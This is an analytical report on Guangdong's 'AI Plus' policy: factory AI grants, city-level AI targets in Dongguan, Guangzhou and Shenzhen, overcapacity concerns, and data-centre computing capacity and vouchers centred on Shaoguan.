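Cities had twelve days from the formal notice, until 1 September 2025, to send in their recommendations. The department had warned in an advance notice that time would be short and asked cities to alert companies early. The paperwork includes a report on the system's trial run, with its error history and emergency drills. A large manufacturer with a projects office could probably assemble all this in August, but it would be much harder for a workshop where the owner also does the accounts.

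### What a factory would receive

The grant covers up to 30% of eligible costs before tax. It is normally at least 3 million yuan and never more than 8 million (about $430,000 to $1.15 million).

Take an imaginary appliance maker in Foshan that installs cameras to find scratches on casings and microphones to detect faulty motors. It spends 20 million yuan before tax:

| Item | Cost (million yuan) | Eligible? |
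|---|---:|---|
| Cameras, microphones and servers | 7.0 | Yes |
| Software and outside developers | 4.5 | Yes |
| Installation and integration by a contractor | 2.5 | Yes |
| Data processing by a contractor | 1.0 | Yes |
| Ordinary machine tools | 3.0 | No |
| Time of the factory's own engineers | 2.0 | No |
| **Total** | **20.0** | **15.0 eligible** |

The department can pay at most 30% of 15 million yuan, or 4.5 million. That is 22.5% of what the company spent, leaving the company to cover the other 15.5 million. The province encourages cities and counties to add money of their own.

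Because of how the rules treat staff time, a factory whose own engineers build most of the system has fewer eligible costs than one that hires a contractor for the same job. The department presumably chose this approach because outside invoices are easier to check than internal timesheets. But it gives less money to companies that build up their own skills, which they'll need when the cameras or the products change.

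The upper and lower limits on the grant matter even more. A project with 40 million yuan of eligible costs would receive 12 million at the full 30% rate, but the cap cuts this to 8 million, or 20%. A project with 6 million in eligible costs could receive at most 1.8 million, which is below the normal minimum of 3 million. A factory needs at least 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in eligible spending to reach that minimum. That is half a year's sales for a company with annual revenue of 20 million yuan, the threshold for an enterprise above designated size.

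### The case for paying afterwards

Officials have good reasons to pay only for finished work. If a supplier goes bankrupt or a model fails to detect scratches, the company bears the loss rather than the province. Reviewers can also inspect a working system, which makes it harder to collect money for a project that exists only on paper.

Companies can still cheat by inflating invoices or buying from a related firm at a false price. The department therefore requires applicants to disclose related-party deals and sign a declaration on prices. Applicants also agree to return the whole grant and accept a five-year ban on applying if they break their commitments. Cities that do poorly in a performance evaluation can receive less funding the following year.

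The province has the same worry about a separate scheme that rewards manufacturing investment in general. In a 2025 letter about it, the industry department told city governments to guard against exaggerated figures and fraudulent claims. Late payment hasn't removed the need for inspections, and the minimum for on-site checks is 30%, so provincial officials may never visit many of the projects that pass.

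The main disadvantage is that companies need the money before the grant arrives. If the Foshan factory borrowed 4.5 million yuan at 5% a year and waited two years for its grant, it would pay 450,000 yuan in simple interest, a tenth of the grant. It would also have to persuade a bank to lend without knowing whether the province would choose the project. A large company can pay for the project from its own cash, so it doesn't depend on the grant.

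Every project in the 2026 pool went ahead without this grant, so none of them needed the payment. But some companies may have invested because they expected such support, and later rounds could encourage others to start projects. That effect is hard to measure, though studies of earlier subsidy programmes offer some evidence on whether recipients became more productive.

The department has a different justification. It calls the winners "benchmark projects" (标杆项目) and wants them to draw private money into AI by giving other companies something to copy. This is reasonable, because a factory manager is more likely to trust a system that already works at a competitor. However, the notice only requires winners to cooperate with monitoring, evaluations and audits, not to open their factories to visitors or publish their results. A company with a real advantage over its competitors has good reason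 to keep its methods secret.

### Help for smaller firms

Officials know that small manufacturers need a different kind of help, and they mostly offer them shared services and advice, which a factory can use before spending any money.

The promotion centres and pilot-testing bases in the manufacturing plan are one form of this. Another is a centre in Guangzhou that MIIT and the provincial government set up to help small firms across the Asia-Pacific region adopt AI. Wang says its job is to introduce simple, easy-to-use tools. Large manufacturers can also pass on tools. Oppein, a Guangzhou maker of fitted kitchens and furniture, uses its own platform to supply simple AI tools to its suppliers and smaller partner factories. A supplier gets a tool that fits its main customer's processes, but becomes even more dependent on that customer.

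Computing vouchers reduce the cost of renting computing power. The province is also adding capital to public loan guarantors from 2025 to 2027, which should make it easier for small firms in general to borrow. Since 2023, the finance ministry and MIIT have run pilots that give selected cities central funds to help small manufacturers go digital. These pilots are better suited to a company that still keeps its orders and stock records on paper, because an AI scheduling system cannot work without those records in digital form.

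In July 2026 the province was planning to list companies' needs, create a pool of service providers and hold events to bring companies and providers together, as Li Gang and colleagues (2026) reported in the *Yangcheng Evening News*. The advisory campaign 粤智赋万企行, roughly "smart support for ten thousand Guangdong firms", followed in the autumn. A deputy secretary-general of the provincial government presented it at a press conference on 20 October, with officials from the industry department, Guangzhou and the smaller eastern city of Jieyang.

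The campaign combines an online AI agent with people who visit companies. Zhang Qiyang and colleagues (2026) call these visitors "translators" in the headline of their report for the news site Southcn. Presumably, a translator can turn a complaint such as "we throw away too many castings" into a specification a software company can use. Small factories may need this help more than another catalogue of products. But good translators are expensive because they must understand both casting and software, and a visit every few months won't keep a system running.

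Beijing announced a similar national campaign on 2 December. MIIT wants at least 1,000 matchmaking events and help for at least 20,000 small and medium-sized firms by the end of 2028, according to Zhou Yuan and Zhang Zhongren (2026), in *拟服务超2万家，人工智能赋能中小企业全国行启动*. Expert teams are to visit companies to identify where AI could help. The ministry also wants at least 1,000 industrial agents and more training for engineers who work on site with customers. On the same day it published a handbook for small firms on what AI is good for, where to use it, how to install it and what can go wrong.

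The national target is small compared with the number of companies. Guangzhou alone has 2.7 million small and medium-sized firms by Wang's count, although many are shops and offices with no production line. The word "served" is also as vague here as it is in Guangdong's plan for AI in research.

Guangdong aims to digitalise more than 4,000 industrial firms in 2026 and to have 9,000 carry out technical upgrades. The first target is equal to about 5% of the province's 76,000 larger industrial enterprises. More than 50,000 of those had already completed a digital transformation by September, Wang reports, so many of the remaining companies are probably harder to reach. Neither target measures AI use, because a factory can count towards the first by installing ordinary production software and towards the second by replacing an old moulding machine.

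## How Guangdong's cities turned the plan into their own targets

In July 2026, the government of Dongguan, a factory city between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, set a target for more than 70% of the city's enterprises above designated size to use AI in production by 2028. The April action plan had left most of the numerical targets to the cities.

Guangzhou and Shenzhen had not waited for the province. Shenzhen's industry bureau published a two-year action plan in March 2025, which the technology news site Laoyaoba (2025) reprinted in full. In February 2026 the city's congress approved Shenzhen's own Five-Year Plan, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026). Guangzhou's plan for its AI industry followed in March, as reported in GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals* (2026). The main AI targets in the four texts are:

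| | Shenzhen action plan | Shenzhen Five-Year Plan | Guangzhou AI plan | Dongguan AI Plus plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Target year | 2026 | 2030 | 2030 | 2028 and 2030 |
| Adoption rate of smart terminals and agents | No figure | No figure | Over 90% | Over 90% by 2030 |
| Larger firms using AI in production | No figure | No figure | No figure reported | Over 70% by 2028 |
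| Companies | Over 3,000 AI firms | No figure | About 10,000 "AI+" firms | At least 800 by 2028 |
| Applications | At least 100 a year in public services | No figure | 1,000 | At least 300 by 2028 |
| Size of industry | Growth of over 20% a year | No figure | 1 trillion yuan, with related uses | 100 billion yuan by 2028, 150 billion by 2030 |

The cities count different things, so their targets can't be compared directly. Guangzhou's 10,000 companies are "AI+" enterprises, which could include a furniture maker that uses a chatbot, while Shenzhen counts AI companies. GMT8 Press describes Guangzhou's future industry as a "trillion-dollar" ecosystem, almost certainly a mistranslation of "trillion-yuan". A trillion dollars would be more than twice the city's GDP, which its Five-Year Plan, *广州市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), puts at 3.2 trillion yuan. Even a trillion yuan is a loose target, because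 it covers "related" applications as well as the core AI industry.

Shenzhen's Five-Year Plan has 22 main indicators and Guangzhou's has 29. None of them measures the use of AI. The closest in Guangzhou's list is the share of core digital industries in GDP, which should rise from 15% to 18%. As with the national plan, targets for AI adoption appear only in lower-ranking documents.

### Dongguan's twenty fields

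Dongguan's government office sent its plan to every town in the city on 16 July. The plan divides the work into 20 fields, compared with seven in the April plan. Nine are newer industries such as robots, chips, batteries and drones. The others include scientific research, traditional manufacturing, farming, schools, hospitals and emergency services.

Only five of the fields have numerical targets of their own:

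- **Research:** 20 agents for scientists and 30 research applications by the end of 2028.
- **Advanced manufacturing:** the 70% target for larger firms by 2028.
- **Devices:** more than 100 "hit" products by 2028.
- **Business services:** over 72.5 billion yuan in revenue for the city's larger software and IT companies by 2030.
- **Health care:** at leading hospitals, 40 uses of AI and a clinical "penetration rate" of over 30% by 2030.

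Dongguan also set targets for the city as a whole. Its AI industry is to reach 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2028 and 150 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 22% a year between those dates. The city gives no current figure for any of its targets, so readers can't tell how far it is from meeting them.

Dongguan's officials took the 90% adoption rate for 2030 from the State Council, and neither defines it. The officials' only change was to drop the "and so on" after terminals and agents, which narrows the target slightly.

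The 70% target for factories also looks copied, since the State Council uses the same figure for 2027. But Dongguan improved on the original by specifying which companies and which activity count. A statistician could ask each of the city's larger firms whether it uses AI in production, and a factory can't meet the target by giving its staff new phones. However, a single inspection camera might count as much as a system that runs the whole plant. The city also says it will "strive" (力争) for this target, which leaves officials room to miss it.

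Dongguan's plan is closest to local business in its passages on traditional trades. The town of Dalang specialises in woollen knitwear and Humen in clothing, and for both the city wants to promote an AI model for garments that helps manufacturers choose fabrics, take body measurements and match colours. The city also plans to automate production lines for drinks and sweets. Toy makers are to use AI to create characters and to develop toys that teach children, keep them company or set them puzzles. The towns of Chashan and Shipai are to get centres that help toy companies with AI, and the city's animation fair is to have AI toys as its theme.

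Another passage promotes software that helps factories design products, quote prices for orders and schedule production. The software would suit a knitwear maker with many small orders, because each order needs its own price and a free machine.

None of these local measures has a number or a date. The plan borrows a target for the adoption of devices and agents that could apply to any Chinese city, but sets none for knitwear or toys. It could have set targets for how many Dalang workshops use the garment model or how much fabric the model saves.

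The plan has no budget either. Officials are to attract special funds and industry funds to the city, so much of the money would have to come from elsewhere. The office of a city leading group on AI coordinates the work, and departments and towns act "according to their division of labour". Shenzhen was more precise in 2025, when it listed the responsible departments after each of its 18 measures. The industry bureau came first for smart products and the education bureau for university courses.

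### Guangzhou's round numbers

Guangzhou has been setting AI targets for longer. The municipal government's *广州市人工智能产业链高质量发展三年行动计划（2021—2023年）* planned 10 AI industrial parks, 100 demonstrations of AI in use and about 1,000 AI companies by 2023. The Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's draft of the next plan, *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, again proposed 10 parks, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 companies, and added one computing platform.

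The 2026 plan calls for 10 shared technology platforms, 100 industry models, 1,000 applications and 10,000 companies. The targets for applications and companies are ten times those in the earlier plans, though the definition of a company is also broader.

A series of targets, each ten times the last, is easy to remember but unlikely to have come from a study of what local companies need. Repeating the numbers in the second plan also makes progress hard to judge, because its thousand companies could be the same thousand as in the first, additional ones, or a more select group of "key" firms.

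Guangzhou has chosen to specialise in industry models and wants to become their "capital". The research priorities in GMT8 Press' *Guangzhou* (2026) include tools that automatically label data for industrial quality inspection. Labelling is slow because someone has to mark the scratches in thousands of pictures. A tool that did this well would be useful to factories across the province.

### Which way the policy travelled

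On paper, AI Plus moves down from the State Council to the province and then to the cities. Dongguan's plan fits this order. It came out after the national and provincial instructions, cites both and repeats the province's slogan.

Shenzhen published its action plan more than five months before the State Council's Opinions, and Guangzhou published its AI plan about four weeks before the April action plan. Baiyun, a district of Guangzhou, announced its own AI policy on 1 April, six days after the city's plan. Baiyun District government's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026) describes grants of up to 10 million yuan and computing vouchers for companies that spend more than 1 million yuan a year on computing. District officials can hardly have designed that policy in six days, so they had presumably been working on it alongside the city.

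The slogan seems to have moved from Shenzhen to the province. In March 2025 Shenzhen promised to apply AI in "all domains, at all times and in all scenarios" (全域全时全场景). Governor Meng used a close variant in January 2026, with "sectors" in place of "scenarios". Shenzhen's Five-Year Plan had switched to "all industries" (全行业) by February, and in April the province put that version in the title of its action plan. Shenzhen was using the slogan before the province published its plan, but both could have taken the wording from an earlier text.

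Guangzhou and Shenzhen even approved their five-year plans before the National People's Congress approved the national outline on 12 March 2026. Guangzhou's congress approved its plan on 21 January, five days before Meng presented the provincial draft, and Shenzhen's followed on 11 February. The Party had already issued guidance. Shenzhen's planners say they worked from three sets of recommendations, issued by the Party's central, provincial and city leaderships.

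The adoption rate is the clearest example of a target that came from Beijing. Shenzhen's action plan of March 2025 has no such target. After the State Council published its figures in August 2025, Guangzhou and Dongguan both set a target of 90% by 2030. Shenzhen still included no adoption rate in the AI section of its Five-Year Plan in February 2026.

This mixture is common in Chinese industrial policy. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies in more than 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They found that city governments tend to follow higher levels of government when they choose which industries to support. But richer regions often try new policy tools first, other places copy them, and higher levels of government adopt them later.

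Guidance from higher levels of government had more influence in cities that were less developed, had fewer connections to those levels, or had leaders facing stiffer competition for promotion. If the same holds for AI, Guangdong's poorer cities outside the Pearl River Delta will follow the provincial plan more closely than Shenzhen does, although they have fewer AI companies and less money to carry it out.

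### Chongqing and Shanghai

Chongqing and Shanghai are cities with the rank of provinces, so their plans can be compared with Guangdong's. In July 2026 Chongqing, in the south-west, added the 90% target for 2030 to its earlier adoption targets in *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026).

Unlike Dongguan, Chongqing publishes a table with starting points. It had 392 AI companies in 2025 and wants 1,000 by 2030, and it plans to go from 85 high-quality datasets to 5,000. But the table has only a dash for the 2025 adoption rate, although the city had already promised to pass 70% by 2026. The plan also says that Chongqing will set up a system to monitor key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements, so officials evidently chose the target before they had a settled way to measure it.

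A note under the table describes the indicators as guidance on direction and a reference for policy. Only two of the 13 are binding, and both are about safety. One limits illegal content in training data to 5%, and the other requires at least 90% of what models generate to pass content checks.

Shanghai's plan for AI in manufacturing, *上海市加快推动“AI+制造”发展的实施方案* (2025), is dated 11 August 2025, ten days before the State Council completed the Opinions. It sets no target for a general adoption rate. Its three-year targets are 3,000 manufacturers using AI, 10 leading industry models, 100 smart products, 100 demonstration applications and about 10 model factories.

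The texts are most alike on new products. Shanghai, Chongqing and Shenzhen all want to develop AI phones, AI computers and smart glasses, and Dongguan's list has phones, computers and wearable devices. All four support humanoid or other intelligent robots and small aircraft. Shenzhen asked for more than 100 popular smart products by 2026, and Dongguan wants 100 by 2028. Chongqing's 2030 computing power target of 150,000 petaflops equals the 150 exaflops in Shenzhen's Five-Year Plan.

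In August 2025 Shanghai called for industrial models that better capture the physics of fluids, electromagnetism and vacuums. Guangdong's June 2026 plan for AI in research lists the same three. It would be unusual for two governments to arrive at this combination separately. Guangdong's officials may have taken the list from Shanghai, or both may have drawn on the same experts or a national text.

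The plans differ more on established industries. Shanghai's covers shipbuilding, aircraft assembly and steel, and calls for AI agents to assist planners, quality inspectors and safety officers at the city's steelworks. Chongqing's includes river shipping and farm machinery for hilly land, and Dongguan's includes toys, knitwear and lychees. Local officials know these trades, and a steel plan would be no use in Dalang. The plans are more alike on robots and smart glasses because every government hopes for a share of the same future market.

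### Copying and overcapacity

President Xi Jinping criticised this habit in July 2025, at a two-day urban policy conference in Beijing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), he complained that new local projects were always in AI, computing power or new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, put the remarks on its front page.

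Six weeks later, the State Council told every province to carry out AI Plus. The two messages are compatible if Xi objected to everyone building an AI industry and the State Council mainly wanted everyone to use AI. Local plans combine building an industry with using AI. A Humen clothing factory that uses AI to choose fabric doesn't take business from an AI company in Chongqing, but Dongguan's 150-billion-yuan AI industry might, because its companies would need to sell to customers that many other cities are also counting on.

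Local officials could fairly answer that they were following instructions. Chinascope, which summarises Chinese-language news, reported that analysts attributed the rush of local investment to calls from the central government.

The economic worry is overcapacity, where an industry can make far more than it can sell at a profit. Each city supports new companies for the jobs and tax revenue. Together, the cities may attract too many companies, which then cut prices to survive. Local governments have reasons to keep their own firms alive, so the surplus can last for years.

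Fang and colleagues found signs of this process in earlier industries. Local governments chose increasingly similar industries over time, and cities in the same province with similar policies tended to protect their own companies by restricting trade with each other. Copying the industries of pioneering cities was often ineffective or even counterproductive. The imitators were worse at choosing policy tools and suitable industries. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary by the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, adds that companies in "follower" cities had lower revenues, profits and productivity.

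Some of that gap may arise because follower cities are often poorer, and their companies might have done worse under any policy. The data also end in 2022, before AI Plus existed. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a city can build a robot industry by repeating what Shenzhen did, since a policy document can't reproduce Shenzhen's suppliers and engineers.

Stricter control from Beijing might not solve the problem. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents and work reports. Industrial policies imposed from above tended to fit local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. When local governments had more freedom, competition between officials distorted which policies they copied from one another. Luo and colleagues estimated the harm from both and concluded that the economic costs of centralising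 policy in China had significantly outweighed the benefits.

By this reasoning, the adoption rate is a poor target for higher levels of government to impose, because it gives Dongguan and Chongqing the same goal regardless of what their companies make. The factory target suits Dongguan better, and the city's officials could improve it by setting separate goals for electronics and clothing.

Foreign governments have their own reasons for concern. Bloomberg linked Xi's remarks to trade tensions abroad as well as falling prices at home. If Chinese cities build more robot and smart-glasses factories than the domestic market needs, manufacturers elsewhere will face very cheap imports. Buyers would benefit at first but could end up with few suppliers outside China.

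Shenzhen wants to become a global supply base for AI hardware. Its Five-Year Plan also calls for exporting a complete "Chinese AI system" that combines Huawei's Ascend chips, the software that runs on them and the technical standards in one package. A foreign customer who bought the package would find it harder to change suppliers later. Dongguan also wants to sell its devices abroad and hopes to help write international standards for them.

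Overcapacity is likely to take different forms across the AI industry. Makers of AI toys and glasses can end up with unsold stock, and computing centres can stand idle. A software company can sell another copy of an inspection model at little extra cost, so the waste in software would come from dozens of teams building nearly the same model, each with a local subsidy. Some duplication is useful, since nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, and competition lowers the price factories pay.

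### "According to local conditions"

The official answer to this is that each place should develop AI according to local conditions (因地制宜), as the State Council says in the Opinions. Dongguan gives the same instruction to its towns, and Chongqing's AI Plus plan of December 2025 gives it to the city's districts.

State media present the result as a sensible division of labour. *2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向？* (2026), a survey of provincial work reports on the news site Huanqiu, describes the provinces' paths as "differentiated". Hebei, the province around Beijing, will support a national data-labelling centre in Baoding, while Henan is building pilot-testing bases for medicine and farming. But three of the survey's examples, Hebei, Beijing and Zhejiang, also plan to add computing power, one of the fields Xi had complained about.

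The national pilot-testing bases are better evidence for the official view, because Beijing has given different places different roles. Shenzhen's bases are for mobile devices and vocational education, while Chongqing's is for recruitment and other personnel services. A company with a new recruitment tool can test it in Chongqing, so Shenzhen doesn't need to build the same facility.

Guangdong's cities have also specialised to some extent, with Guangzhou emphasising industry models and Shenzhen chips and devices. Dongguan overlaps with Shenzhen, but this may be less wasteful than it looks, because a company can design a product in one city and manufacture it in the other next door.

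But adapting to local conditions also means leaving some fields to other cities, and Dongguan's plan shows little sign of that. Alongside toys and clothing, its 20 fields include chip design, new drugs, flying vehicles and self-driving cars. The last four are also in Shenzhen's Five-Year Plan.

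## Data centres, chips and the supply of computing power

Data centre capacity is easier to check than AI adoption, because an inspector can count the racks and read the electricity meter. Guangdong's clearest records come from Shaoguan, a former heavy-industry city in the province's mountainous north. By September 2026 its data centres had room for 170,000 racks of equipment, but their electricity use had peaked at about 100 megawatts, although customers had signed orders for more than thirty times that amount.

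### Where the computers go

Shaoguan hosts one of ten national clusters under "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算), a scheme to move computing from crowded coastal cities to places with cheaper land and power. Four national bodies approved the cluster in February 2022, and it is the only one in South China. It has 6,277 mu (about 420 hectares) of planned building land, according to *AI的风吹向粤北* (Fu Jing, 2026), an account of a visit for the financial news agency Cailian Press. A developer there usually needs eight to ten months to turn a plot of land into a working data centre.

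Electricity accounts for about 60% of a data centre's operating costs, according to Xie Jinbao, a deputy director of Shaoguan's development and reform bureau. He says it costs 0.11 yuan less per kilowatt-hour in Shaoguan than in the Pearl River Delta. Both figures appear in Xinhua's *“算电协同”这本账，韶关怎么算？* (2026), which was produced with help from the agency's own AI system. At that difference, a data centre drawing a steady 10 megawatts would save about 9.6 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year.

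Power is cheaper still in the western clusters. Lao Yuting, whose company runs one of Shaoguan's first large data centres, told Fu that computing vouchers bring Shaoguan's computing costs roughly level with the west's. Shaoguan can also offer a short network delay, which the west can't. Hu Linguo and Li Xingzi (2026) report in *算力赋能 文旅增色* that a signal on the main fibre lines takes 1.3 milliseconds to reach Guangzhou and 1.66 to reach Shenzhen. A factory's total delay also includes its local connection and the time the model takes to produce an answer.

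Zheng Liyao, co-founder of a research firm that follows the computing industry, told Fu that these delays are short enough for training models, processing data in batches and some real-time uses. A few milliseconds wouldn't matter to a toy factory that sends the day's photographs north overnight to retrain its inspection model, but a robot arm that has to stop before it hits someone needs a computer inside or beside it.

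Guangzhou's industry bureau applies a similar rule in its consultation draft *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施*, which reserves small data centres in the city for work that needs a delay under 10 milliseconds and has to stay local. The delay over fibre to Shaoguan is well under that limit, so the requirement to stay local probably matters more.

The province published its own computing plan for 2026 to 2030 on 26 November 2026. It aims to place capacity for industrial networks, self-driving cars and automated trading close to Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, in areas with a good supply of clean power (Securities Times, 2026, *广东省重磅部署，万亿级算力产业链迎利好*). Dongguan is to concentrate on manufacturing and smart devices, and Huizhou, on the coast east of Shenzhen, is to explore a very large cluster connected directly to a nuclear power station. Officials also support studying undersea data centres on the western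 side of the Pearl River estuary.

Guangzhou and Shenzhen also have national supercomputing centres, which traditionally serve scientists, and their own AI clusters. In March 2026 Shenzhen switched on an 11,000-petaflop cluster built entirely with Chinese chips, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

A city can also use computing power outside its borders. The financial news service 智通財經 (2026) reported in January that Guangzhou encourages its companies to explore "computing power enclaves" at the national hubs. The hubs provide the land and electricity, while the customers and software companies stay in Guangzhou. The Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's 2024 draft AI plan called for better network links to Shaoguan and to Gui'an, a hub in the south-western province of Guizhou.

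### How much capacity the province has

China measures AI computing power in petaflops and exaflops. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and an exaflop (EFLOPS) is a thousand petaflops. Chinese news reports often shorten petaflops to "P", so "51,000 P" means 51 EFLOPS.

Exaflops figures also depend on the precision of the calculations. AI models can work with less precise 16-bit numbers (FP16), while scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which take a chip much longer to process. LineShine, an all-Chinese machine whose chief designer runs Shenzhen's supercomputing centre, became the world's top-ranked supercomputer in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops at 64 bits, according to 广东省高性能计算学会's *重磅登顶全球 TOP500* (2026). Shenzhen's new AI cluster is rated at five times as many exaflops, but the two figures almost certainly use different precisions, so they don't show which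 machine is more powerful.

Guangdong's targets have changed a great deal in three years:

- **2023:** the province aimed to have the most AI computing power in China by 2025, 鉅亨網 reported, but attached no number.
- **2024:** measures translated by CSET called for over 40 EFLOPS of computing power by 2025 and over 60 by 2027.
- **November 2026:** the new plan calls for over 1,000 EFLOPS of AI computing by 2028 and over 2,500 by 2030, with 4,000 as the stretch goal. It specifies FP16, according to 第一财经's *广东：到2028年智算规模突破1000 EFlops（FP16）* (2026).

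The 2024 measures do not specify a numerical precision and cover all computing, so part of the increase from 60 to 1,000 may come from a change in how computing power is counted. Officials also seem to have badly underestimated demand. Shaoguan alone had 51 EFLOPS of AI computing installed by late October 2026, according to 南方日报's *韶关上架智能算力达5.1万P，建成6个万卡集群* (2026).

News reports on the November plan don't give the province's current total computing power, so it is hard to check whether Guangdong met the 2023 goal, but it seems doubtful. Guizhou passed 150 EFLOPS in 2025 (China Daily, 2026), nearly four times Guangdong's target for that year. In June 2026, *算力突围 生态聚力* (Pan Liang, 2026) made the more modest claim that Guangdong was near the top of a national computing index.

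China had 1,882 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, by the industry ministry's count in Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,450 by the end of July, according to 新华社's *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026). If the ministry also counts at FP16, Guangdong's 2030 target of 2,500 EFLOPS is about as much as the whole country had in the summer of 2026. The national total grew by 30% in those four months, so the target isn't absurd. But Shaoguan hopes for only 800 EFLOPS by 2030 and Shenzhen's Five-Year Plan has 150, so well over half of the 2,500 would have to come from other places or later increases.

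### Built, signed and used in Shaoguan

Shaoguan's officials publish figures often, and the figures describe very different stages of construction:

| | In place | Signed or due by end of 2026 | Planned for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 6 running (August) | 26 signed (November) | Not given |
| Racks | 170,000 (September) | 300,000 | 1 to 1.2 million by 2030 |
| AI computing | 51 EFLOPS (October) | Over 100 EFLOPS | 250 EFLOPS by 2027, 800 by 2030 |
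| Electricity | Peak of about 0.1 gigawatts (September) | Orders for 3.5 gigawatts (November) | Not given |

The 2030 range for racks comes from two city sources. Xie gave Hu and Li Xingzi the higher number. The lower number, a million racks with 750 EFLOPS, is in a draft city plan from the same month, which Weng Jian (2026) reported on for the Securities Times. In November the city was also advertising 1.69 million planned racks, without giving a date.

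In June, Lin Chunting (2026) reported in *抢滩算力，近千亿投资流向粤北山城* that Shaoguan would have more than 100 EFLOPS installed by the end of the year. Yangcheng Evening News' *Hong Kong's computing 'guardian' Shaoguan extends data services to global markets* (2026) reported 30 EFLOPS installed that month and a forecast of 110 by December. The city added 21 EFLOPS in the next four and a half months. To reach 100, it would have to add another 49 in about ten weeks, nearly five times the earlier pace. This is possible if several large customers install their servers at once, but it leaves little room for delays.

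The investment total is also uncertain. Hu and Li Qingzhao (2026) report in *抢抓数字经济机遇* that officials at a promotion event on 3 November cited 26 projects worth 111.6 billion yuan (about $16 billion). In August, Fu had reported the same amount for 23 projects, so at least one of the totals was probably out of date. The amount also seems to leave out most of the computers, since Lin reports that the orders signed by June could lead to 500 billion yuan of server purchases.

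These figures do not measure how much the installed chips are used, and neither the city nor the data-centre operators appear to have published a utilisation rate for the cluster. Fu found that customers had taken more than 60% of the building meant for small and medium-sized clients at the site of China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. This is only a partial indication of use, because rented racks can stand idle and occupancy may differ in other buildings.

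The electricity figures are a better check. The cluster used 250 million kilowatt-hours from January to July 2026, an average of about 49 megawatts and more than it used in the whole of 2025. Chinese statistics usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts of equipment. On that basis, 170,000 racks could draw about 425 megawatts, and the peak of 100 megawatts would mean that only around a quarter of the space was in use. This estimate is rough, because operators may not have fitted out all the racks and customers were still moving in, but it suggests that Shaoguan had far more space than it was using in the summer of 2026.

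Shaoguan's data centre cluster could later run short of power. Its peak load was 7.7% of the capacity of the transformers serving it, which puts their capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts. All the signed equipment running at full power would need 3.5 gigawatts. Over a year it would use nearly 31 billion kilowatt-hours, about three times the city's current yearly surplus of 10 billion. Shaoguan can buy more power because it lies on the lines that carry electricity from western China to the coast, and it plans large solar farms on land too rocky to cultivate. Its electricity is cheap now, but the price may rise when the data centres need most of it.

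Under the provincial plan, by 2028 green power is to supply over 80% of data centres' electricity, and new large centres must have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.2. PUE is the total electricity a centre uses divided by the part that reaches the computers, so at 1.2, cooling and other equipment use a fifth as much electricity as the computers. China Unicom's Shaoguan site, which Fu describes as low-carbon, has a PUE of 1.248 and would narrowly miss the standard for new large centres. News reports on the plan mention no limit on data centres' total electricity use.

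Shaoguan's customers are the main reason to be cautious about treating the cluster as evidence for AI Plus in factories. Tencent, Alibaba and Douyin, the company behind China's version of TikTok, have brought or plan to bring work there. China Unicom built four of its buildings to order for large internet and AI companies, and one for all other customers. Shaoguan also has national permission to process data from Hong Kong and Macao and send back the results. This work can help factories indirectly, through better models and cheaper cloud services. But chatbots and video recommendations could take up most of the cluster's capacity, while manufacturers such as toy makers use hardly any of it.

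### Vouchers and the computing pool

Guangzhou's 2024 draft AI plan describes a voucher scheme for renting AI computing power, capped at 100 million yuan a year across the city and 3 million yuan for each company. If every recipient got the maximum, a year's funding would cover 33 companies.

Under the draft, a factory could benefit like this:

1. It chooses a project that trains or applies a large model for its industry.
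2. It rents AI computing from a provider with no ownership ties to it, so that it can't collect a subsidy for paying itself.
3. It separates the computing from the rest of the bill, because the voucher excludes storage, networks and security.
4. The city pays a share of the computing cost, up to the yearly limit.

The draft doesn't specify the share. Suppose it is 30%, and an imaginary clothing manufacturer in Guangzhou hires an engineer to adapt a garment model to its own fabrics:

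| Item | Yearly cost (yuan) | Covered? |
|---|---:|---|
| Rented AI computing | 200,000 | Yes |
| Storage | 20,000 | No |
| Network connection | 15,000 | No |
| Security services | 5,000 | No |
| Outside engineer | 160,000 | No |
| **Total** | **400,000** | **200,000 covered** |

The voucher would be worth 60,000 yuan (about $8,600), or 15% of the total. The manufacturer would still pay 340,000 yuan, nearly half of which would go to the engineer. If it applied instead for a voucher from Guangzhou's Baiyun district, it would get nothing, because that scheme requires spending of at least 1 million yuan a year on computing.

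A factory that only wants cameras to look for loose threads might not qualify for the voucher, because the Guangzhou draft is for large industry models. An inspection model is usually small and often runs on a computer the factory has bought. The voucher is therefore more useful to a software company that trains models for many factories than to a single workshop. The workshop could still gain if the software company passed on the saving.

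The computing pool addresses the separate problem of finding capacity. In its 2024 measures, the province proposed a platform to schedule work across data centres with different owners and chips, and wanted the centres to share capacity efficiently by 2027. A public computing platform for the Greater Bay Area opened in Shaoguan in June 2026. Guangzhou plans its own platform to manage over 80 of the 100 EFLOPS the city wants by 2027.

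The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state research institute, describes the general method in *智能算力服务研究报告*. Data centres first label their capacity in a standard way so that the platform can identify what each offers. A customer then requests computing power through a single online interface. Software matches the job to suitable chips, and the customer pays for metered use. Ideally, the customer wouldn't need to know whether the job ran in Shaoguan or Shenzhen.

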